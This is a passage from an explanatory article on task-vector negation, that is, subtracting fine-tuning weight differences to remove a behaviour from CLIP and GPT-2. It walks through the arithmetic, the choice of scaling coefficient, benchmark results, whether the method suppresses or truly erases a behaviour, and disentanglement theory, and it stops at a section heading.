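# Why subtracting a task vector removes a behavior with limited collateral damage

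## Task vectors, and what subtracting one does

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights after training on some task and its weights before. It has one number for each weight, so it can be added to or subtracted from the network's weights. Adding it to the original network gives the network the skill. Subtracting it usually makes the network much worse at the task and only slightly worse at other things. This seems odd because the subtraction changes most of the network's weights at once, and its other abilities depend on those same weights.

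*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for practical uses, such as stopping a language model from producing abusive text, or an image classifier from recognizing faces or reading personal details off a photograph. Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted ability is expensive, and often nobody knows which training data produced that ability. Subtraction needs neither the original training data nor a second round of pre-training.

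### The vector and the subtraction

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines pre-training as the initial training on a large dataset. This produces the pre-trained weights, written θ0. Fine-tuning continues from there on a smaller, more specific dataset and produces new weights, θft. Ilharco and colleagues define a task as any dataset together with the loss function used for fine-tuning on it. This definition is loose enough to usefully cover both recognizing traffic signs and writing insults.

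The task vector, τ, is what fine-tuning added to each weight:

τ = θft − θ0

Negation means subtracting a scaled copy of this vector from the pre-trained model, which gives a model with weights

θ0 − ατ

The scaling coefficient α sets how much of the vector to subtract, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Both operations work weight by weight, so they only make sense between models with the same architecture.

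Suppose a network has two weights, which are (2.0, 1.0) after pre-training and (2.6, 0.8) after fine-tuning. The task vector is the difference, (0.6, −0.2). Subtracting it from the pre-trained weights gives (1.4, 1.2).

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, θft | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Pre-trained, θ0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Negated, α = 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Negated, α = 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
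| Negated, α = 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

All five points lie on a straight line that starts at the fine-tuned model, passes through the pre-trained model and continues beyond it. Rearranging the formula shows this too, since θ0 − ατ equals (1 + α)θ0 − αθft. This is an extrapolation, meaning a weighted average in which one of the models, here the fine-tuned one, has negative weight.

Negation subtracts the task vector from the pretrained weights, moving the model from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.4, 1.2). *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes subtracting a clean task vector as a more precise "undo", but literally undoing the fine-tuning would only move the model from (2.6, 0.8) back to (2.0, 1.0), where it is as good at the task as it was before fine-tuning. No training run visited (1.4, 1.2), and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that a network with those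 weights works at all. The main explanation offered for why it does is weight disentanglement, the property that moving along one task's vector changes the outputs only on that task's inputs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) treats this property as the condition for task arithmetic to succeed.

The method grew out of work on interpolating between the pre-trained weights θ0 and the fine-tuned weights θft. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes mixing the two with a coefficient between 0 and 1, to gain accuracy from fine-tuning without losing the pre-trained model's reliability on unfamiliar kinds of images. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, used the same mixing to improve a model on its weak tasks while preserving its performance on strong ones. In December 2022, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues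 named the direction from θ0 to θft a task vector and went beyond interpolation. They pointed to the patching work's observation that, on the way from θ0 to θft, accuracy on the fine-tuning task can rise a lot while accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changes. If the two are that independent in this direction, it is at least plausible that they are also independent when moving from θ0 in the opposite direction.

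### Logits, accuracy and perplexity

Many experiments on negation use CLIP, an image classifier that takes its class names as text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its caption get similar encodings. To classify an image, the user supplies candidate names, and CLIP picks the one whose encoding is most similar to the image's.

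CLIP's design suits weight arithmetic. A conventional classifier needs a new final layer for each new set of classes, so θft contains weights that θ0 lacks. CLIP builds that layer from the class names, and Ilharco and colleagues freeze it during fine-tuning, so each weight in θft has a counterpart in θ0.

The model computes a logit for each candidate class, which is a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest logit, and accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct.

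Accuracy discards a lot of information. Suppose the class with logit 2 is the right one, and an edit lowers that logit to 1.1 while the others stay the same. The probability of the right class drops from 0.67 to about 0.45, but the prediction, and therefore the accuracy, doesn't change. If the edit lowers the logit to 0.9 instead, the prediction flips. So steady accuracy on another task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outputs may have changed a good deal without changing the predictions. This matters for the theory because weight disentanglement is a claim about outputs.

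A language model also produces logits, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. There is rarely a single right continuation, so the usual score is perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual token, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

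where t is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower is better. Google offers the rough reading that perplexity is the number of guesses needed to hit the right word.

Perplexity depends on how one measures it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the tester has to cut a long text into windows. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Hugging Face reports a perplexity of 19.44 for GPT-2 Large, one of several sizes of the model, when the windows do not overlap, and 16.44 when each window advances by only 512 tokens. The three-point difference comes entirely from how the text was cut. A claim that an edit raised perplexity by half a point is therefore meaningful only if the tester measured the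 original and edited models in the same way.

### Choosing how much to subtract

To make a language model less abusive, one first trains a copy of it to be more abusive. Ilharco and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. For image tasks, they fine-tuned CLIP for 2,000 steps on the task's ordinary training images, as they would have to build a better classifier. The fine-tuned model is needed only for its weights, θft.

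The usual baseline for forgetting is gradient ascent, which fine-tunes the model to raise the loss on the target data instead of lowering it. This loss has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep raising the loss indefinitely, and this can damage the model's other abilities. A task vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which lowers the loss toward a floor. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges and takes this as a sign that it is less prone to forgetting too much. Convergence fixes only the vector, so the size of the subtraction still has to be chosen.

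Choosing α requires testing the edited model on a target task and a control task. The target task is the task or behavior the edit is meant to remove, and the control task is one it should leave alone. For CLIP, the usual control is ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. For GPT-2, Ilharco and colleagues used perplexity on Wikipedia text. Any loss of performance outside the target task is collateral damage, even if no control task measures it.

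For image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues tried every α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest at which the edited model retained at least 95% of the pre-trained model's accuracy on the control task. If the pre-trained model scores 80% on that task, for example, the edited model must score at least 76%. If it scores 77% at α = 0.60 and 75.5% at α = 0.65, they would choose 0.60. For language models, they used steps of 0.1 and kept the largest α that left perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. Each trial takes little compute because changing α means redoing a subtraction and a test, with no further training.

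This rule caps the damage on the control task in advance, so a small loss on ImageNet is partly a product of the selection. The informative number is how far performance on the target task fell within that allowance. Comparisons with other methods matter for the same reason. Ilharco and colleagues also moved the weights along a random vector, scaled to match the task vector's length in each layer, to test whether the direction matters or whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

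Others fix the effect on the target and let the collateral damage vary. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply negation to robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They look for the smallest α at which the robot never succeeds at the target skill, then measure how well it still performs its other skills. They get the vector by fine-tuning a base model on one skill, but subtract it from a second model that has already learned ten. Collateral damage figures under this rule and the 95% rule measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

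One can also evaluate an edit across a sweep of α instead of at a single value. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) calls an edit selective when performance on the removed task falls much faster than performance on the controls. On this view, the sign of selectivity is a gap between the two curves that persists over a range of α.

### What "removed" can mean

Saying that subtraction removes a behavior can mean three things. The first is that the target behavior declines, so the edited model classifies traffic signs badly or writes fewer insults. The second is that the model's other behavior stays intact. The third, and most ambitious, is that the knowledge is gone, meaning that the weights no longer contain what the behavior needs and the model would have to learn it as if for the first time. Each claim needs separate evidence.

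Reducing the target behavior is easy if nothing else has to be preserved. Replacing every weight in CLIP with a random number would leave it unable to recognize traffic signs, or anything else. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that any forgetting method can succeed by removing so much that the model becomes useless, and that it is doubtful whether this counts as success.

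Control tasks can only show that the behaviors they test are preserved. A model can keep its ImageNet accuracy and lose something that nobody tested. Wang and colleagues add that single predictions can be a poor guide to behavior that unfolds over time. A robot's movement changes its next camera image, so a small error in one step affects the next, and an edit that looks harmless one prediction at a time can still make the robot fail the whole task.

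Even if both of those tests come out well, so that the model fails at the target and does everything else as before, the behavior may have been either suppressed or erased. In suppression, the model stops producing the behavior, but its weights still hold what is needed to produce it. In erasure, that information is gone. Bogen and colleagues warn against treating the suppression of outputs as a substitute for removal. Removing information also doesn't guarantee that the output is suppressed. A model that never trained on a particular phone number may still produce it, because it has learned from other phone numbers what they look like.

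*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for edits that make a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without a precisely specified set of data. By this standard, a lower score on the target is not always better. The retrained model might still get some answers partly right by inferring them from everything else it learned, so a model that always fails could be further from the goal than one that sometimes fails.

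Negation fits this standard poorly. It uses the fine-tuning data to find a direction in weight space, and the pre-trained model may never have seen those data. Any ability the model had at the target came from its pre-training data, usually from examples that nobody has listed, so there is no obvious set to leave out and no retrained model to compare with. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* describes the model after subtraction as having "unlearned the knowledge", which is a much stronger claim than the arithmetic supports.

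Negation changes the model's weights, unlike a filter on its outputs, but researchers disagree about whether such changes should be classed as removal or suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, classes methods that change the parameters, typically by gradient ascent, as intended for removal. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent as suppression, and Bogen and colleagues count further training and model editing among the ways to suppress outputs. Suppression seems the safer starting assumption for negation, because a change in the weights doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Finding out requires a relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes the edited model on the lost skill and compares how quickly the skill returns with how quickly a model that never had it can learn it.

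## Image classifiers: how much is forgotten and what it costs

Most of the evidence on negation in image models comes from one benchmark, which Ilharco and colleagues built around CLIP. It has eight target tasks, each a dataset with its own classes. Cars covers car makes and models, DTD covers textures, GTSRB covers German traffic signs, and SUN397 covers scenes such as churches and towers. EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain satellite and aerial photographs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. ImageNet is the control task throughout.

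The benchmark uses three CLIP models, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches into which the model divides an image. For each model and task, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, computed its task vector and subtracted only that vector, choosing α by the 95% rule. This gives 24 edited models, each meant to have lost one task.

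### The average result

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight tasks.

| Model and task | Pre-trained | Negated task vector | Random vector | Gradient ascent | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, target | 48.3 | 24.0 | 45.7 | 2.73 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 63.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 0.25 | 48.2 |
| ViT-B/16, target | 55.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 | 1.93 | 92.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 0.68 | 58.3 |
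| ViT-L/14, target | 64.8 | 19.0 | 60.9 | 3.93 | 94.0 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 16.3 | 72.6 |

On ViT-L/14, negation lowers the average target accuracy from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy falls from 75.5% to 72.9%. Bigger models forget more, even though they start better at the tasks. Average target accuracy drops by 24.3 points for ViT-B/32, 33.9 for ViT-B/16 and 45.8 for ViT-L/14.

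The 95% rule largely determines the ImageNet accuracy. It sets a minimum of 71.7% for ViT-L/14, 64.9% for ViT-B/16 and 60.2% for ViT-B/32, and all three averages are within 1.2 points of their minimum. A much less precise edit would have produced nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but less forgetting.

Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vector with a random vector of the same length in every layer. On ViT-L/14, either edit lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, to 72.9%. The task vector lowers accuracy on the target task by 45.8 points, while the random vector lowers it by only 3.9, to 60.9%. Since the vectors have the same length, the extra forgetting comes from the task vector's direction, not its size.

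As α increases along the task vector, accuracy on the target task at first falls faster than accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, so some intermediate values of α give models that do badly on the target but still do well on ImageNet. Along the random vector, the two accuracies fall at more similar rates, and no such models appear.

This comparison is cleaner on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-B/32, the smallest model. There, the random vectors for EuroSAT and MNIST left ImageNet accuracy at exactly 63.4%, so they can hardly have changed the model at the chosen α.

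In the fine-tuned column, moving forward along the whole task vector lowers ImageNet accuracy by 15.2 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.9 for ViT-L/14, so these directions do matter for ImageNet. The difference between the models may partly explain why the larger one forgets more. If moving backward also lowers its ImageNet accuracy less, the search can go further before accuracy reaches the floor.

### Gradient ascent gets a rougher deal in the table

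Gradient ascent lowers target accuracy further than negation does, but it also severely reduces accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-B/32 ends at 0.25%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the 1,000 classes, and ViT-L/14 ends at 16.3%.

The two methods were not tuned equally, though. Ilharco and colleagues chose the size of the subtraction to preserve ImageNet accuracy, whereas they ran gradient ascent with the same settings as ordinary fine-tuning and no comparable safeguard. In an appendix, they limited the effect of gradient ascent by interpolating between the pre-trained model and the model it produced. This recovered most of the lost control accuracy and even gave a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than subtracting an ordinary task vector.

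So gradient ascent also finds a selective direction, at least close to the pre-trained weights, and the collapse in the table comes from following it too far. The table is good evidence against unrestrained gradient ascent, but it gives little reason to think subtraction is the better way to find a direction. Subtraction's advantage is convenience, since anyone can compute a task vector from a published fine-tuned model.

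### Some tasks resist

The averages hide a wide spread. These are the figures for ViT-L/14, again in percent.

| Target task | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Negated | ImageNet after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.4 | 99.8 | 2.69 | 74.9 |
| GTSRB | 50.6 | 99.3 | 6.45 | 72.2 |
| SVHN | 58.6 | 98.0 | 6.71 | 72.7 |
| EuroSAT | 60.2 | 99.2 | 7.33 | 73.3 |
| RESISC45 | 71.0 | 96.9 | 19.7 | 72.9 |
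| DTD | 55.4 | 83.7 | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| Cars | 77.8 | 92.8 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| SUN397 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 50.8 | 72.6 |

MNIST is by far the best case. Its accuracy falls to 2.69%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, and the edit lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points, to 74.9%. Since that is far above the floor of 71.7%, the search for α probably stopped because it had reached 1, the largest value on the grid. SUN397 is the worst case, because the edited model still classifies half the scenes correctly.

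One possible explanation is that SUN397 and Cars resemble the control task. ImageNet has classes for minivans, jeeps and limousines, so an edit that damages car recognition might also lower ImageNet accuracy. The search would then reach the 95% floor at a small α. To test this, Ilharco and colleagues removed the overlapping classes from the control using WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. They dropped everything under "wheeled vehicle" for Cars, and everything under "structure" and "geological formation" for SUN397. Accuracy after negation stayed at 32.0% on Cars and went from 50.8% to 48.1% on SUN397, so overlap accounts for a few points at most.

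They found that the accuracy gained from fine-tuning was a better predictor. The more a model gained on a task, the more it lost when they subtracted the task vector. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SUN397 by only 14.1 points, and subtraction lowered it by only 17.5. They guess that when training improves a task only slightly, the task vector points less clearly toward better performance, so its opposite points less clearly toward worse performance. Subtracting a task vector would be unlikely to do anything useful if fine-tuning had gained nothing at all.

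The relationship is loose. Across the eight rows above, the correlation between points gained and points lost is about 0.25, mostly because MNIST gained only 23.4 points but lost 73.7. Points lost are an awkward measure, however, since a task that starts at 50% can't lose 70 points. Measuring the loss as a share of the original accuracy raises the correlation to about 0.67, though eight tasks are too few to show much more than a tendency.

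Ilharco and colleagues call this a limitation of the method, because fine-tuning adds little to a model that already shows a behavior strongly. For such cases they recommend the direction from gradient ascent. High starting accuracy doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. Accuracy on MNIST began at 76.4% and fell to almost nothing, while accuracy on SUN397 began lower and mostly remained. SUN397 differs in that fine-tuning could raise its accuracy only to 82.4%.

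Ilharco and colleagues also tested two uses that motivated the method, removing a model's ability to read text and its ability to recognize faces. For reading, they wrote the name of a wrong class across scenes from SUN397 and fine-tuned CLIP to predict the written words instead of the scene. Subtracting the resulting vector greatly reduced the ability to read, especially in the larger models, with little change on ImageNet. For faces, they used close to a million pictures of about a thousand celebrities. Negation lowered accuracy here too, but less effectively, which they suggest is because fine-tuning had improved accuracy only slightly. If so, negation may work poorly on a model that is already good at recognizing faces.

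### The result depends on the fine-tuning run

In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) repeated the benchmark under the same 95% rule and got almost the same averages. Their best single task vectors, chosen from many, left ViT-L/14 with 19.17% accuracy on the target tasks and 72.09% on ImageNet. On ViT-B/32, target accuracy after negation varied by up to 15 points depending on fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate and how the training images were altered. Settings that preserved ImageNet accuracy well tended to produce less forgetting, and vice versa. Someone who fine-tunes only once and subtracts the result will probably do worse than the published figures.

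Kim and colleagues fine-tune up to 30 copies of the model with different settings and combine all the resulting task vectors instead of choosing the best one. They average each entry that has the same sign in every vector and set the rest to zero. Only 5–10% of the entries remain nonzero, yet subtracting the combined vector makes the model forget more than subtracting the best single vector does, at about the same control accuracy. Accuracy on the target task falls to 17.32% on ViT-L/14 and to 20.76% on ViT-B/32, compared with 23.63% for the best single vector on ViT-B/32.

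This makes negation somewhat less strange. Subtracting an ordinary task vector changes most of the network's weights, but most of those changes seem to be unnecessary. Some of the useful direction is evidently still spread over weights whose signs conflict between runs. When Kim and colleagues kept only those entries, accuracy on Cars with ViT-B/32 fell to 40.2%, compared with 27.4% when they kept only the entries whose signs agreed and nearly 60% for the untouched model.

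A rough copy of the direction can also be enough. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) compressed the eight task vectors into four to save storage, then rebuilt approximations of the originals from the four. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that best reproduce a larger set. Subtracting the rebuilt vectors from ViT-L/14 left accuracy at 17.8% on the targets and 72.4% on ImageNet, about as good as with the originals. The rebuilt vectors did clearly worse on ViT-B/32, where target accuracy was 31.9% instead of 24.0%. When Zeng and colleagues projected the vectors onto four random directions instead, target accuracy on ViT-L/14 stayed at 58.9%. This is a weaker test than the random vector of matching length, because four random directions in a space with one dimension per weight capture almost nothing of the original vector.

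### Larger α and a second control

All of these results come from experiments with one control task and a rule that limits the strength of the edit so that the control never loses much accuracy. *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, from October 2026, instead fixes the strength in advance and measures two controls, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a set of small pictures in 100 everyday classes). It covers the same eight target tasks and four models, which makes 32 combinations. The models are large versions of CLIP and of three relatives trained on other data or with other methods (OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP).

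The fine-tuning differs from the original benchmark only in being low-rank. Training adds a product of two thin matrices to some attention layers and leaves the other weights unchanged. The task vector is that product, and the edit subtracts it from the model it came from. Before the edit, average accuracy is 58.3% on the target, 77.0% on CIFAR-100 and 71.5% on ImageNet. The table gives the change in percentage points.

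| α | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −22.0 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | −30.1 | −13.4 | −1.6 |
| 1.5 | −35.7 | −22.7 | −2.9 |

At α = 1.5, the models keep 96% of their ImageNet accuracy on average, enough to pass the 95% rule, but lose almost 30% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy. If CIFAR-100 had been the control task, the average model would already have failed the rule at α = 0.5.

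The original benchmark didn't measure CIFAR-100, and its vectors came from fine-tuning the full network, so they wouldn't necessarily cause the same losses. But its ImageNet figures can't rule out similar damage, because they cover only ImageNet and a model's other abilities may be much more vulnerable.

The damage may come mainly from a few tasks. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* also reports CIFAR-100 accuracy after adding each vector, which is the same as fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning on traffic signs lowers accuracy by 30.8 points and on house numbers by 17.7, while the other six tasks lower it by 1.4 on average. If subtraction follows the same pattern, two of these edits do severe damage and the rest do little. Traffic sign and house number images are small and often blurry, like those in CIFAR-100, which might explain the larger drops. However, MNIST's digits are just as small, and fine-tuning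 on them lowers accuracy by only 3.8 points.

Gradient ascent looks bad on both controls. On three of the models, a short run on 200 images lowers average target accuracy from 56.4% to 7.7%, but CIFAR-100 accuracy falls from 73.3% to 26.6% and ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 55.7%. A longer run lowers target accuracy to 4.1% and CIFAR-100 accuracy to 3.6%. Neither run interpolates back toward the original model, so the better trade-off Ilharco and colleagues got that way remains untested on CIFAR-100.

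### A longer sweep, with edits from the same model and from others

Subtracting one model's task vector from another model has almost no effect, even if the two have the same architecture, because they store the same skill in different weights. When *Platonic Task Arithmetic* does this at α = 1, target accuracy changes by only 0.02 points on average, and control accuracy doesn't change either.

To get around this, the paper records what fine-tuning did to a model's outputs instead of its weights. The method takes about thirty unlabeled images per class and notes how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the similarity between each image's encoding and that of each class name. It then looks for a matrix A that would produce the same changes in the model to be edited, when applied to that model's own image encodings. Adding the skill means moving an encoding f in the direction Af, and removing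 it means replacing f with

f − αAf

In most of the models, one can build this step into the last layer, so the edit changes no other weights. The edit is related to negation, but it does not subtract a task vector from the whole network. Its advantage is that the record of similarities can come from any model. The next table compares edits that use a record from the edited model's own fine-tuned copy with edits that use one from a different model. The four edited models, the eight tasks and the starting accuracies are the same as before, and the figures are again changes in percentage points.

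| α | Same model: target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Other model: target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −12.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −24.8 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −22.1 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| 0.75 | −31.7 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −28.5 | −2.7 | −5.0 |
| 1 | −36.3 | −2.7 | −4.2 | −32.9 | −5.1 | −8.4 |
| 1.5 | −42.4 | −6.6 | −9.8 | −38.9 | −11.0 | −16.3 |
| 2 | −46.7 | −11.8 | −17.1 | −43.0 | −18.1 | −24.5 |
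| 3 | −50.8 | −23.9 | −32.4 | −47.9 | −31.7 | −39.3 |
| 4 | −52.6 | −35.2 | −44.1 | −51.0 | −42.8 | −50.0 |

As α grows, each further point of forgetting comes with a larger loss on other tasks. With a record from the same model, raising α from 0 to 0.25 lowers target accuracy by 14.0 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.3. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers target accuracy by another 5.9 points and ImageNet accuracy by 27.1. The edit is selective up to about α = 1, and beyond that the controls fall about as fast as the target or faster. The paper explains that A depends only on the task to be removed, and nothing in the calculation protects other tasks. Once the target behavior is mostly gone, a larger α just keeps moving all the other encodings. The paper recommends using the smallest α that forgets enough, whereas the 95% rule selects the largest α that keeps the control's loss within the limit.

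At α = 1, borrowing the record from another model roughly doubles the damage to the controls and produces slightly less forgetting. The damage also depends on the model being edited. With borrowed records at α = 1, OpenCLIP loses 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and shows 27.6 points of forgetting, while EVA-CLIP loses 8.1 and shows 38.2.

Whether the last-layer edit is better than subtracting the task vector depends on the control task. With the same model and α = 1, the last-layer edit lowers accuracy by 36.3 points on the task to be forgotten, 2.7 on CIFAR-100 and 4.2 on ImageNet. Subtracting the task vector lowers it by 30.1, 13.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. The last-layer edit does much less damage on CIFAR-100 but more on ImageNet, so a benchmark with only one of these controls could make either method look more selective.

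## Theory: why the target changes and other inputs do not

A theory of negation has to explain both why the model gets worse at the target task and why it stays about as good at everything else. Weight disentanglement, the property researchers most often cite, concerns only the model's behavior outside the target task. Treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights gives a simpler explanation of why it gets worse at the target task.

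### What weight disentanglement requires

Write f(x; θ) for the logits that a network with weights θ gives for an input x. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* starts with several tasks, each with its own task vector τₜ and its own set of possible inputs Dₜ, such as all photographs of traffic signs. No input may belong to two of these sets. The network is weight disentangled if, for all coefficients αₜ in some range,

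f(x; θ0 + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ0 + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ0 + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ0) when x is in none of the sets

Only the traffic sign vector, then, affects the model's output on a traffic sign, however many other vectors someone has added or subtracted. No vector affects the output on a picture that belongs to none of the tasks. This doesn't require the outputs to change linearly with the weights.

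Negation uses a single vector with coefficient −α, and for that case the definition shrinks to one line:

f(x; θ0 − ατ) = f(x; θ0) for every x outside D

The definition does not restrict whether or how outputs change for inputs inside D. A vector can satisfy it whether subtraction ruins, improves or has no effect on traffic sign recognition. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* acknowledges that a disentangled model may still perform badly on a task.

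The definition also doesn't identify a cause. The paper rightly calls it trivial to see that weight disentanglement is equivalent to task arithmetic working as intended, since the two definitions are rearrangements of each other. It is therefore nearly circular to say that negation spares other tasks because the network is disentangled.

The definition can be tested by measuring the disentanglement error. For a pair of tasks, this error compares a model edited with both vectors to a model edited only with the vector for the input's task. It is the sum, over the two tasks, of the fraction of inputs on which the two models' predictions differ. If one vector is subtracted and the other has a coefficient of zero, the error reduces to the fraction of the other task's inputs on which the subtraction changes the prediction. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* computed the error for CLIP ViT-B/32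 on 2,048 test images per dataset, with coefficients from −3 to 3. It was low in a region around the pre-trained weights and increased when the coefficients exceeded 1. Disentanglement in CLIP is therefore approximate and local, which fits the finding that large values of α damage the control tasks about as fast as the target.

### Reversing what fine-tuning added

For small changes in the weights, one can approximate a network's output with a first-order Taylor expansion:

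f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) gives how much the output for x changes per unit change in each weight. The dot product multiplies each weight's change by that sensitivity and adds up the results. A linearized model uses the right-hand side as its output, so the formula is exact for it however large τ is.

Call the last term s(x). It is what fine-tuning added to the logits for x. Replacing τ with −ατ multiplies it by −α, so the negated model has logits

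f(x; θ0) − αs(x)

Subtracting the task vector reverses the direction of each change that fine-tuning made to the class scores. Fine-tuning on the target task mostly raises the correct class's score relative to the others, so subtraction mostly lowers it. The example below uses a target image with three candidate classes.

| Logits | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B |
|---|---|---|---|
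| Pre-trained | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Added by fine-tuning, s(x) | +2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Negated, α = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.95. Negation with α = 0.5 lowers it to 0.19, and the model now picks class A. A smaller α would also change the answer. The correct class starts with a lead of 0.5 over class A, and fine-tuning increases that lead by 3. Subtraction therefore reduces the original lead by 3α, and the answer flips once α exceeds 1/6. In general, the answer flips when α times the lead gained in fine-tuning exceeds the original lead.

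Now take a control image with the same pre-trained logits, on which fine-tuning had little effect, say s(x) = (0.1, −0.1, 0). At α = 0.5 its logits become (1.95, 1.55, 1.0). The lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, but the answer stays the same. Accuracy is preserved as long as αs(x) is too small to overturn the lead, even though strict disentanglement would require s(x) to be exactly zero here.

This account explains several results on CLIP. A random vector of the same length also changes the target's logits, but it does not systematically shift them against the correct class, so it causes little forgetting. MNIST accuracy can fall below chance because subtraction pushes the correct class's logit below those of other classes, whereas a model that had only lost the ability to tell digits apart would score around chance.

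The theory also explains why tasks that gain more from fine-tuning tend to lose more from subtraction, and perhaps why the gain in accuracy predicts the loss so loosely. The loss depends on how much fine-tuning increases the correct class's lead, which can keep growing after the answer is already right. Accuracy on MNIST rose modestly, but the lead may have grown a lot, since the fine-tuned model gets nearly every digit right. The lead probably grew much less on SUN397, where the fine-tuned model still makes many mistakes.

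One can reach the same conclusion through the loss, without linearizing the outputs. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, consider fine-tuning by plain gradient descent, with one step per pass through the whole training set. After one pass, the task vector is exactly

τ = −η∇L(θ0)

where L is the loss on the target task and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Subtracting ατ therefore moves the weights by +αη∇L(θ0), and this is a step of gradient ascent. For a small step, the target loss rises by about αη times the squared length of the gradient, which is positive unless the model was already at a flat point of the loss.

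So negation and gradient ascent start in the same direction, at least in this idealized case. Gradient ascent then recomputes the gradient at every step from a model that is getting worse, so the errors tend to grow, and the gradients grow with them. Negation instead continues in a straight line, along a direction found during training while the loss was falling. This fits the finding that gradient ascent works well only when one interpolates back toward the pre-trained model.

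For longer fine-tuning, the match is only approximate, with an error that depends on the square of the learning rate. But Zhou and colleagues found on image datasets that the first pass tends to contribute the largest share of the total gradient, and that the gradients of the first five passes all have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first. They note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to more advanced optimizers such as Adam. The CLIP experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, on batches of 128 images, so the theorem suggests the direction of τ in those experiments but doesn't prove it.

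The linear account has a similar problem, because CLIP does not behave linearly during fine-tuning. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested this by putting task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into the linear formula. The resulting models classified images significantly worse than the fine-tuned models at all three sizes of CLIP, whereas an accurate formula would have done about as well. The gap was smaller for larger models.

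Sign reversal requires only that equal steps forward and backward along τ have roughly opposite effects, which can be true of a nonlinear function too, as it is of x³ around zero. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that, in image models of the kind CLIP uses, subtracting a task vector changes a layer's activations by approximately the negative of what adding it does. This is the best reason to think that the worked example above carries over to real networks. The paper also describes the subtraction as a loss of task-specific information, but this doesn't follow from the result. Activations that move the opposite way still move in a way that depends on the task, and the information may well survive in them.

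### How the change spreads to other inputs

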